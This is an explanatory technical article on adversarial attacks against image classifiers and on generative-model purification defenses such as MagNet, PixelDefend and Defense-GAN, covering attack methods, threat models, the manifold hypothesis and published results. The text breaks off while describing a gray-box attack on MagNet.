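# Defending image classifiers by projecting inputs onto generative models: MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

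## What are these defenses meant to stop, and how are they judged?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, deliberate changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, could make such a network choose the wrong class. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. One group of defenses, mostly from 2017 and 2018, tries to clean the picture before classifying it. A second network, trained to produce clean images, replaces each incoming picture with a similar one, which the classifier then labels.

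Purification is any step that tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reaches the classifier. Projection is a kind of purification that replaces the image with a nearby point on, or closer to, the set of images a generative model has learned. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) used autoencoders, *PixelDefend* (Song and colleagues) used a density model, and *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used the generator of a generative adversarial network. Part of the appeal was that nobody had to retrain the classifier or know in advance which attack was coming.

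### Adversarial examples and budgets

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example for an image x, which is an image x′ that is close to x under some distance measure but that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true class of x. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes a human annotator in its definition. The network must label the two images differently, the annotator must label them the same, and the images must be close together in the annotator's own feature space. Nobody can compute distances in that space, so researchers use simpler measures.

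Meng also requires that an adversarial example not be an image that occurs naturally for the task. Meng added this condition to exclude ordinary test errors, but it also makes every adversarial example unnatural by definition, and MagNet's design depends on adversarial examples being unnatural.

The simpler distances are norms of the difference v = x′ − x, taken over all the numbers that make up the image:

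‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that differ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance the attacker may use.

Suppose the budget is ε = 8 in L-infinity on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes every one of them by the full amount produces an L2 distance of about 1.74 and an L0 distance of 1,024, counted in pixels. Turning one grey pixel from black to white gives a distance of exactly 1 in L0, L2 and L-infinity. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller in L2 but about 32 times larger in L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the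 Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

Carlini and Wagner report plain L2 distance on the 0 to 1 scale, whereas Athalye and colleagues normalise L2 distance by the number of pixels, so the two papers' figures cannot be compared without conversion.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. It is only an upper limit on the system's security, because a weak attack makes the defense look stronger than it is, and proving that no attack within the budget can succeed is much harder than running a few. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a second classifier on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks against it that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images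 they tried.

The MagNet paper counts its defense as correct on an adversarial example if it either classifies the image correctly or rejects it, so the reported accuracy combines both outcomes. The MagNet and Defense-GAN tests use untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong class. These are a stricter test of a defense than targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out because they must produce one chosen class.

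### The attacks

Four attacks recur in the original evaluations. All of them use the gradient of some objective with respect to the pixels, which shows how to adjust each pixel so that the objective changes fastest.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the training loss J for the true class y, keep only its sign at each pixel, and move every pixel by the full budget:

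x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

They attribute FGSM's success to networks behaving almost linearly. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε however large n is. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

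Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the step with a smaller size α. After each step they clip the image back into the allowed range around the original:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)))

This is the basic iterative method (BIM). They used α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps by a rule that gives ten when ε = 8. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it from random points within the budget and run it many times. For some images they made 100,000 restarts and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The "projection" in PGD is the clipping step and does not involve generative models.

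*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches, with no fixed budget for the size of the change. For a linear classifier of two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest L2 step to the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖². A real network is nonlinear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the step, and repeats until the answer changes. It then overshoots by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the average perturbation was 20% of the image's L2 length, compared with 100% for FGSM. DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which Meng used against MagNet.

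The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search as an optimisation with two competing terms, the size of the change δ and a penalty f that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel staying in the valid range

The constant c sets the balance, and Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search. The penalty uses logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. In the untargeted form, let Z(x′, y) be the logit of the true class and M(x′) the largest logit among all the others:

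f(x′) = max(Z(x′, y) − M(x′), −κ)

The parameter κ sets the confidence. At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling as soon as a wrong class's logit equals the correct class's, so the result is just over the decision boundary. At κ = 20, it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 20, which makes that class several hundred million times as probable as the correct one. High-confidence examples need larger changes, but they transfer better, meaning that an example made for one model is more likely to fool another. Carlini and Wagner proposed building these examples on an unprotected network and feeding them to the protected one, as a simple test that any new defense should pass.

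### What the attacker knows

Adding a network in front of a classifier creates a new system, and the results of an attack depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the added network. In an oblivious attack, the attacker doesn't know about the defense and targets only the classifier. In a gray-box attack, the attacker also knows the defense's design and training data, but not its trained parameters. In a white-box adaptive attack, the attacker knows the parameters too and attacks the classifier and defense together. This can require techniques such as BPDA, which replaces the defense with a simple differentiable approximation when computing gradients, and EOT, which averages over the defense's random choices.

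The original papers use different terms, and the meaning of "black-box" varies between them. In the MagNet paper, the attacker always knows the classifier and its parameters, and "black-box" means only that the attacker doesn't know the defense. In the Defense-GAN paper, a black-box attacker knows neither the classifier nor the defense. This attacker takes 150 images held out from the test set, creates synthetic variants of them, asks the target system to label these, and trains a substitute classifier on the labels. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute to generate adversarial examples, which must transfer to the target.

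| What the attacker knows | Plain term | Meng | Samangouei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the labels returned for chosen images | transfer from a substitute | not considered | black-box |
| The classifier, not the defense | oblivious | black-box | not a separate level |
| The classifier, and the defense except its parameters | gray-box | gray-box | not a separate level |
| Classifier and defense in full | white-box adaptive | white-box | white-box |
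| All of this and the random seed | white-box adaptive, with known randomness | not a separate level | white-box, revisited |

High accuracy against MagNet's black-box attacker therefore means something different from high accuracy against Defense-GAN's. MagNet's attacker can compute exact gradients of the real classifier but doesn't try to get past the defense, while Defense-GAN's has to work from an imitation of the target. Neither result shows how well the system withstands an attack on the whole of it. Extra information cannot hurt a competent attacker, so if a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, the white-box attack is probably at fault, as Athalye and colleagues point out. This check can be applied without knowing the details of a defense.

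### The models behind the defenses

An autoencoder is a network made up of an encoder, which turns an image into a hidden representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation back into an image. Training adjusts both so that the output matches the input, commonly by minimising the mean squared difference between them. An autoencoder trained on digits should reproduce a clean digit well and an unfamiliar image badly.

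A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while G learns to produce images that are harder to tell apart from real ones. The generator range is the set of all images G can produce. Samangouei and colleagues use the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that uses a different loss and trains more stably.

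An autoregressive density model assigns a probability to every possible image. It takes the pixels in a fixed order, predicts a distribution for each from the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities of the actual pixel values: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on to the last pixel. This gives a direct score for how typical an image is of the training data, which a basic GAN does not provide.

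### The test images

MNIST contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Without attacks, classifying them is nearly a solved problem, and Meng's classifier reached 99.4% accuracy. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and size but shows ten kinds of clothing, which are harder to tell apart. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Meng's classifier got 90.6% of its test images right, and the one Athalye and colleagues trained got 95%. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Classifying a face by one yes-or-no attribute can be easy, but reproducing a face closely is much harder for a generative model than reproducing a digit.

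MNIST is easier to defend than CIFAR-10, so a purification method's success on MNIST is a poor guide to how well it will work on other datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other would undo most changes smaller than 0.5. This shortcut does not work on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues used no purification and trained their classifiers directly on PGD examples. Against their strongest attacks, the classifiers kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST attacker could change each pixel about ten times as much.

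### Chronology

- May 2017: Meng and Chen release MagNet. In November 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner publish an attack that defeats it.
- July 2017: Shiwei Shen and colleagues release APE-GAN, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's November paper covers this defense too.
- October 2017: Song and colleagues release PixelDefend, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts for 2018. In February 2018 Athalye and colleagues reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.
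- ICLR 2018: Samangouei and colleagues present Defense-GAN. The February 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues already contains an attack on it, which leaves 55% accuracy on MNIST at a normalised L2 distance of 0.005.

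## Why should moving an input onto the data manifold remove an attack?

Projection relies on the manifold hypothesis, the claim that the natural images of a task lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A classifier trains only on images near that set, so its training does not determine how it behaves elsewhere. If attacks work by pushing an image off the set, moving the image back should undo them. The defender would need only clean images to learn where the set lies.

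### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat from close up. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving it. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and most points in that space look like static. Handwritten digits differ in slant, stroke width and size, and changing any of these gradually traces a curve through the space. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of a three-dimensional object seen under different lighting, and attributes the low dimension of such data to the constraints of physical laws.

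Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the manifold hypothesis controversial but repeat two arguments for it. Small changes in contrast or brightness turn any natural image into another natural image, and pixels chosen at random almost never form a meaningful picture. They estimated the dimension of several datasets from the distances between images. In a d-dimensional set, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d, so the spacing of an image's nearest neighbours gives an estimate of d. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a GAN, varying only 10 of its 128 latent numbers, and got estimates near 10. For real images, they estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 150,528 numbers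 per image, depending on how many neighbours they used.

Other methods give different estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, and estimates that MNIST has about 97 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 18. Both estimates are much smaller than 784, but one is at least seven times the other. The difference matters for the defense because an attacker can move an input along each dimension of the manifold without leaving it.

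### The four premises

The argument for projection needs four things to be true:

1. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional set.
2. Adversarial perturbations move images away from that set.
3. The nearest point on the set has the same true label as the original image.
4. The classifier labels that point correctly.

The founding papers all assume some version of the claim about natural images. Meng cites it as something researchers speculate or believe. Samangouei and colleagues show theoretically that if a GAN has enough capacity and its training converges, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generator output shrinks to zero. This result covers only clean images. For attacked images, they hypothesise that projection will reduce the noise, reasoning that the noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

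Meng informally claims that attacks leave the manifold "with high probability". But the formal definition counts only unnatural inputs as adversarial examples, so this is true by definition and no experiment could produce a counterexample. Meng also approximates the set of natural images by existing datasets. Hardly any altered image is in those datasets, so in practice even one that a person would take for an ordinary digit counts as unnatural.

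In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) test whether attacks move images out of the region of natural images, which they describe in terms of probability. They propose that adversarial examples lie where the training distribution has low probability, and that classifiers fail there because of covariate shift, a mismatch between training inputs and later ones. They compare this mismatch to training on MNIST and testing on photographs of house numbers. Their density model assigned lower probabilities to attacked images than to clean ones.

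Low probability alone does not make a classifier fail, however. When Song and colleagues added random noise of up to 8 levels per pixel to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the number that fell below a probability threshold rose from 175 to 9,874, yet their classifier's accuracy dropped only from 92.0% to 87.3%. They argue that this tolerance comes from the network's design and that the data do not guarantee it. To show this, they define a classifier that is identical except that it answers at random below the threshold. They calculate that it would classify about 90.6% of clean images correctly but only 11.0% of noisy ones. Similar accuracy on natural images therefore does not guarantee similar behavior on images just outside that distribution.

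More recent measurements suggest that classifiers have a lot of room for error outside the natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the natural images of each CIFAR-10 class with the set of all inputs that a standard classifier assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. They sampled the classifier's set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the classifier was confident. They counted about 10 significant directions of variation for the natural images and 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the classifier's set. A thin but strongly curved set could also have a high count, but a nearest-neighbour method, which is less open to this problem, gave about 20 dimensions for the natural images and at least 500 for the classifier's set.

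Salvatore and colleagues propose that a small change is enough to reach the wrong class because a set filling so much of the space passes close to every image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose to the maximum. All this makes it plausible that most misclassified inputs near an image lie off the manifold, but some could still lie on it.

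The nearest point on the manifold keeps the true label if the classes are far enough apart. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), 2023 work by Brown and colleagues found that images of different classes seem to lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. If any two of these manifolds are at least 2r apart and a perturbation is shorter than r, the altered image is less than r from the manifold of its own class and more than r from all the others, so the nearest point has the right label. This is not guaranteed if the gaps are smaller or the perturbation is larger.

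Song and colleagues limit how far PixelDefend may change each pixel, and assume that such small changes preserve the true label. They acknowledge that a large limit may let the defense change the image's meaning. In the extreme case, it would turn every input into the single most probable image. Meng requires an ideal reformer to leave the classification of normal images unchanged and to bring adversarial images close to normal ones. A reformer that turned an altered 4 into a clean 9 would meet both conditions as worded, so Meng must also rely on the autoencoder's output resembling its input.

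Projection helps only if the classifier labels the restored image correctly. The original image lies on the manifold, so the point nearest the altured image is at least as close to it as the original is. The projected point is therefore at most twice the length of the perturbation from the original, and the classifier has to be right at every point on the manifold where the attacker could make the projection land. Song and colleagues expect it to be right there because it was trained on images of high probability. Samangouei and colleagues also try training the classifier on the generator's reconstructions, which resemble the images it will receive after projection. Researchers later found adversarial examples on the manifold itself, which made this premise the hardest to defend.

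The accuracy figures in these papers depend on all the premises at once, so a low figure does not show which one failed. The attack may have stayed near the manifold, the projection may have produced an image of the wrong class, or the classifier may have misclassified a correctly restored image.

### An example on a circle

The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Let the data lie on the unit circle in the plane, with one class on the right half and the other on the left. A classifier computes a score for each point (u, v) and chooses the right-hand class when the score is positive:

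f(u, v) = u − 10(u² + v² − 1)

On the circle, u² + v² = 1, so the bracket is zero and the score is u. The classifier correctly classifies every point it could have trained on, and would still do so with any other number in place of 10. Suppose an attacker moves the point (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1), a distance of about 0.141. The score falls from 1 to 1.1 − 10 × 0.22 = −1.1, and the classifier chooses the wrong class.

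Projecting a point onto the circle means dividing it by its distance from the centre, which for (1.1, 0.1) is about 1.105. The result is about (0.996, 0.091), which has a score of 0.996 and which the classifier again labels correctly. Projection removes the radial part of the perturbation but leaves a rotation of arctan(0.1/1.1), or about 0.091 radians, so the projected point is still about 0.091 away from the original.

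The rotation is harmless here because the class boundaries are far away, at the top and bottom of the circle. Now suppose the classifier mislabelled the arc between 0.08 and 0.10 radians. It would still classify (1, 0) correctly, but projection would move the altered point into that arc. An attacker could also move (1, 0) along the circle by 0.141 radians. The altered point would then already be on the circle, so projection would not change it.

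### Attacks along the manifold

The same reasoning carries over to images, again as an illustration with simplified assumptions. Take an image x on a k-dimensional manifold in a space of n dimensions. The tangent space at x is the flat k-dimensional space that best matches the manifold there. Let P be the orthogonal projector onto it, the matrix that keeps the part of any vector lying in the tangent space and discards the rest. A perturbation δ then splits into two parts:

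δ = Pδ + (I − P)δ

Pδ is the part of the perturbation tangent to the manifold, and (I − P)δ is the part normal to it. When δ is small, projecting x + δ gives approximately x + Pδ. On the circle, Pδ is (0, 0.1), which is slightly longer than the actual displacement of 0.091 because the circle curves away from its tangent.

Suppose that the classifier's decision depends on a linear score w·x and that the attacker has an L2 budget of ε. Without a defense, the perturbation changes the score by w·δ. After projection, it changes the score by w·Pδ, which equals (Pw)·δ because P is symmetric. The largest changes the attacker can cause are therefore:

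without projection: ε‖w‖

with projection: ε‖Pw‖

Projection helps to the extent that the classifier's weight vector w points away from the manifold. If w is perpendicular to the tangent space, Pw is zero and small perturbations don't affect the classifier's output after projection, but if w lies entirely in the tangent space, projection gives no protection.

Random noise spreads its length evenly over all n directions, so on average only a fraction k/n of its squared length falls in the tangent space, and projection keeps about √(k/n) of its length. For MNIST, where n = 784, this is 0.36 with k = 100, which is close to the higher estimate, and 0.13 with k = 13, the top of Pope's range. A defense tested on random noise would therefore look very good, especially if the manifold has few dimensions. But if an attacker keeps δ in the tangent space, projection removes none of it, because Pδ =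 δ.

The calculation also shows why an oblivious attack overstates the protection. Let r be the ratio ‖Pw‖/‖w‖, and suppose it is 0.36, a typical value for weights pointing in a random direction. An oblivious attacker, who ignores the defense, chooses δ in the direction of w, and the change that gets through is r², or 0.13, of the undefended maximum. An attacker who knows P chooses the direction of Pw and achieves r, or 0.36. The oblivious attack therefore makes the defense look almost three times as strong as it is. For a trained classifier, r is probably higher than for random weights, because the classifier has to respond to differences between natural images.

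Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker's influence over the score depends on the sum of the absolute entries of w before projection and of Pw after it, rather than on the lengths of these vectors. The sum can be larger for Pw, because the projector may spread one large weight over many pixels. Even an exact projection can therefore increase the attacker's influence over the score.

### Earlier work

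The idea of returning points to a manifold is older than research on adversarial examples in deep networks. *Manifold Denoising* (Hein and Maier, 2006) treats each data point as a point on an unknown manifold plus random noise in every direction. Its method links each point to its nearest neighbours, moves it towards their weighted average, rebuilds the links and repeats. Hein and Maier tested it on 500 points from a sine curve placed in 200 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.4 in every coordinate. By their formula, this noise adds 64 to the expected squared distance between any two points, while the squared distance between the ends of the clean curve is only about 39. Ten rounds reduced the noise considerably, but also flattened the curve and shortened its ends.

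Hein and Maier then ran the method on all ten handwritten digits at once, using the MNIST and USPS datasets. It turned some digits into other digits. They explain that these were unusual examples that lay closer to another digit's manifold. The nearest point on the manifold can therefore have the wrong label even when the noise wasn't chosen to cause this.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders to restore images in which randomly chosen pixels had been set to zero. They wanted good starting weights for deep networks, not security, but their geometric explanation of the method also suits the later defenses. Corrupted images usually lie further from the manifold than clean ones, so the autoencoder learns to move points from less probable to more probable regions, and to move them further when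 they start further away. But training minimises the average error over random corruptions, whereas an attacker looks for the perturbation that the autoencoder handles worst.

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) put autoencoders in front of MNIST classifiers, three years before MagNet. They first trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial examples back into the original images and leave clean images unchanged. Without it, four classifiers got nearly every adversarial example wrong. With it, their error rates were between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder had been trained on attacks against a different classifier. Gu and Rigazio also trained a denoising autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise, using no adversarial examples. At the lower of two noise levels, it reduced the error rates to between 4.9% and 11.5%. This was strong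 early evidence that a defense could remove oblivious attacks without having seen any.

They then treated the first autoencoder and the classifier as a single network and attacked the combination. The average distortion, their measure of the size of the change needed, fell from between 0.084 and 0.098 for the classifiers alone to between 0.038 and 0.051 for the combined networks. For the convolutional network it fell from 0.095 to 0.038. In the linear L2 calculation above, an exact projector can never make an attack easier, because Pw is never longer than w. The autoencoder must therefore have amplified some small changes to its input, which an exact projector would not do. Gu and Rigazio suggest that it had blind spots because its training did not involve the classification task.

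They concluded that an attacker can always backpropagate the error signal through any preprocessing step and find new adversarial examples. They instead trained the classifier with a penalty on how much each layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. This raised the average distortion of the adversarial examples to between 0.102 and 0.107, but attacks still succeeded on every image.

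## How does MagNet work, and does a random choice of autoencoder protect it?

MagNet puts autoencoders in front of a classifier, as Gu and Rigazio had done, and adds detectors that can reject an image. Meng accepts that an attacker who knows every parameter can defeat the system, and proposes training several autoencoders, picking one at random and keeping the choice secret. Carlini and Wagner later broke this version of the defense without knowing which autoencoder was in use.

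MagNet's design follows from two explanations of why classifiers fail. An image, such as a picture with no digit in it, may lie far from the manifold, and the classifier is wrong because it must still choose a digit. Or the image may lie close to the manifold, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. The detectors are meant to reject distant images, and the reformer to move nearby ones back towards the manifold. The name comes from comparing the manifold to a magnet, which attracts nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

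### The detectors

Every image goes to the detectors first, and MagNet rejects it if any one of them objects. The basic detector runs the image through an autoencoder, ae, and measures the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

The autoencoder was trained only on clean images, so Meng treats a large error as a sign that the image is far from the manifold. A larger p gives more weight to the pixel with the largest error, while p = 1 counts all errors in proportion to their size. Meng found that p = 1 and p = 2 were enough.

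The defender sets the threshold using only clean validation images. They first choose a limit on the false-positive rate, which is the share of these images that the detector rejects by mistake. Meng writes that the threshold should be the highest that keeps the rate below this limit, but must mean the lowest, because raising a threshold never adds false positives. On MNIST the limit is 0.1%, or 5 of the 5,000 validation images. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.5% for this type of detector.

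A small perturbation may hardly change the reconstruction error, so on CIFAR-10 Meng adds detectors that use the classifier itself. They compare P, the class probabilities that the classifier gives for the image, with Q, those it gives for the autoencoder's copy. For a clean image the two should be similar. For an adversarial image, Meng observed, they can differ widely even when the image and its copy look alike. The measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

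JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),  where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all classes i of P(i) · log(P(i)/M(i)). The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more.

This measure fails when the classifier is very sure of both answers. Suppose there are only two classes, and the wrong class leads by 20 in the logits for the attacked image and by 10 for its copy. The autoencoder has halved the lead, but both probabilities are so close to 1 that the divergence is only about 0.00002. Meng therefore divides every logit by a temperature T before converting the logits to probabilities:

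pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

With T = 10, the leads become 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises roughly a thousandfold, to about 0.018. A low temperature works better against low-confidence attacks, and a high temperature works better against high-confidence attacks. MagNet uses two such detectors, with T = 10 and T = 40, each with a false-positive limit of 1%.

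### The reformer

An image that passes the detectors goes to the reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the image. Meng considered adding random noise instead, but noise disturbs clean and adversarial images alike and makes no use of what the training images have in common.

The MNIST reformer halves the height and width of the image in its middle layers, where it keeps three 14 by 14 maps. This reduces 784 numbers to 588. Pope and colleagues estimated that MNIST has 7 to 13 dimensions, which would allow far more compression.

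The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no bottleneck. Its three convolutional layers compute each new value from a 3 by 3 patch of the previous layer and never reduce the resolution. Each hidden layer holds three 32 by 32 maps, or 3,072 numbers, as many as the image, so the network has enough capacity to copy its input, including any perturbation. The training does the most to discourage copying, because Meng adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to the input and trains the network to restore the clean image.

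In MagNet's CIFAR-10 reformer, each output pixel depends only on a 7 by 7 patch of the input, and the whole network has about 250 parameters. (Meng's architecture table gives the last layer a single output channel, presumably by mistake, since a colour image needs three.) A network this small can learn to smooth out fine noise, but it cannot represent what horses or lorries look like. The reformer is therefore closer to a trained smoothing filter than to a projection onto the manifold of natural images, so its CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence for or against projection.

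### Results against oblivious attacks

The table shows accuracy on the attacked images in Meng's main tests. It omits the smaller L-infinity budgets, where MagNet scored at least 96.0%.

| Attack (norm; budget on MNIST / CIFAR-10) | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L-infinity; 0.01 / 0.05) | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
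| BIM (L-infinity; 0.01 / 0.025) | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| BIM (L2; 0.5 / 0.25) | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| BIM (L2; 1.0 / 0.5) | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool (L-infinity) | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

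MagNet's lowest accuracy under attack is 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10. Some of the MNIST attacks were very weak. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM with a budget of 0.25, and at Meng's budget of 0.01 the undefended classifier still got 91.1% of the images right. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks are a more serious test because they nearly always fool the undefended classifier.

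In these figures, rejecting an adversarial image counts as correct and rejecting a clean one counts as an error. This is how MagNet could score 100.0% on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 but only 86.8% on clean ones, where the classifier alone scored 90.6%. The detectors' false-positive limits add up to 2.5 percentage points, so false rejections can explain at most about two thirds of the 3.8-point drop in clean accuracy. The rest must come from the reformer blurring clean images. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%.

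In the L2 rows for CIFAR-10, MagNet surprisingly did better against the larger budget. Meng's tests with the Carlini-Wagner attack at different confidence levels explain why. At low confidence, the perturbation is small and the reformer usually removes it. At high confidence, the reformer fails, but the perturbation is large enough for the detectors to flag. Neither works well in the range between, so an attacker should aim for it. Meng reported that CIFAR-10 accuracy dipped in this range but stayed above 80% at every confidence level from 0 to 100.

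### The autoencoder as a secret key

When Meng ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, every adversarial example succeeded. Meng argues that this is unavoidable because MagNet and the classifier together form another classifier. The combined classifier would have to agree with human judgment on almost every image off the manifold to have no adversarial examples, and nobody knows how to build such a classifier.

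MagNet borrows an idea from cryptography. A good cipher's design can be public because its security depends on a secret key, and an attacker can do no better than try every possible key. In MagNet, the autoencoder serves as the key. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session, test set or even image. This defends only against gray-box attacks, and it works if the attacker cannot predict the choice and an adversarial example made for one autoencoder seldom works against another.

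To make the autoencoders differ, Meng trains n of them together with this loss, in which ā(x) is the average of their n outputs:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second subtracts a bonus for outputs that differ from the average. A little algebra shows how weak the bonus is. The first sum always equals the second sum plus n · MSE(x, ā(x)), so the loss can also be written as:

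L(x) = n · MSE(x, ā(x)) + (1 − α) · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

Meng chose α = 0.2. At that value, disagreement between the autoencoders still raises the loss, though by 20% less than without the bonus, and the loss is lowest when they all reproduce the image perfectly. A value above 1 would reward disagreement but make the reconstructions worse. In either case, the loss measures differences between output images on the training data. It does not measure whether an attack on one autoencoder works against another, which is what the defense depends on.

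Meng tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders of the same architecture, training them separately for 3 epochs (passes through the training set) and then together for 10. Meng used the Carlini-Wagner attack to build adversarial examples against each autoencoder, then ran them through all eight. With the targeted autoencoder, accuracy was 0.0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. With any other autoencoder, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%, averaging about 92.6%.

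When MagNet picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%. This follows from the other figures. The defender picks the targeted autoencoder one time in eight, when accuracy is zero, and 7/8 of 92.6% is 81.0%. A larger collection would bring accuracy closer to 92.6% but never above it, so the protection comes from attacks failing to transfer between autoencoders, and the random choice adds nothing beyond that. Drawing a new autoencoder for every image also lets an attacker try again. Someone who submits the same adversarial image eight times has a 66% chance of meeting the targeted autoencoder at least once.

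The attack in this test was also weaker than it could have been. The published Carlini-Wagner attack handles a single network, so Meng removed the detectors. Meng reasoned that using high-confidence examples without detectors would be unfair, and so set the confidence κ to 0. But examples at κ = 0 lie just across the decision boundary of one system, so even a slightly different autoencoder may move them back across it. Meng did not try attacking all eight autoencoders at once, although the argument for diversity assumes that such an attack is hard.

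### Carlini and Wagner's gray-box attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried an attack on many autoencoders at once. Earlier research on transfer had found that adversarial examples built to fool several models are more likely to fool another. Their attacker obeys the gray-box rules and never sees the defender's parameters:

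1. The attacker trains 32 autoencoders using MagNet's published design, to serve as stand-ins for the defender's detectors and reformers. The defender has 16 others.
2. The attacker sets the thresholds of the stand-in detectors so that they reject 1% of clean images. The real detectors reject only 0.1%, so an image that passes the stricter copies is more likely to pass the originals.
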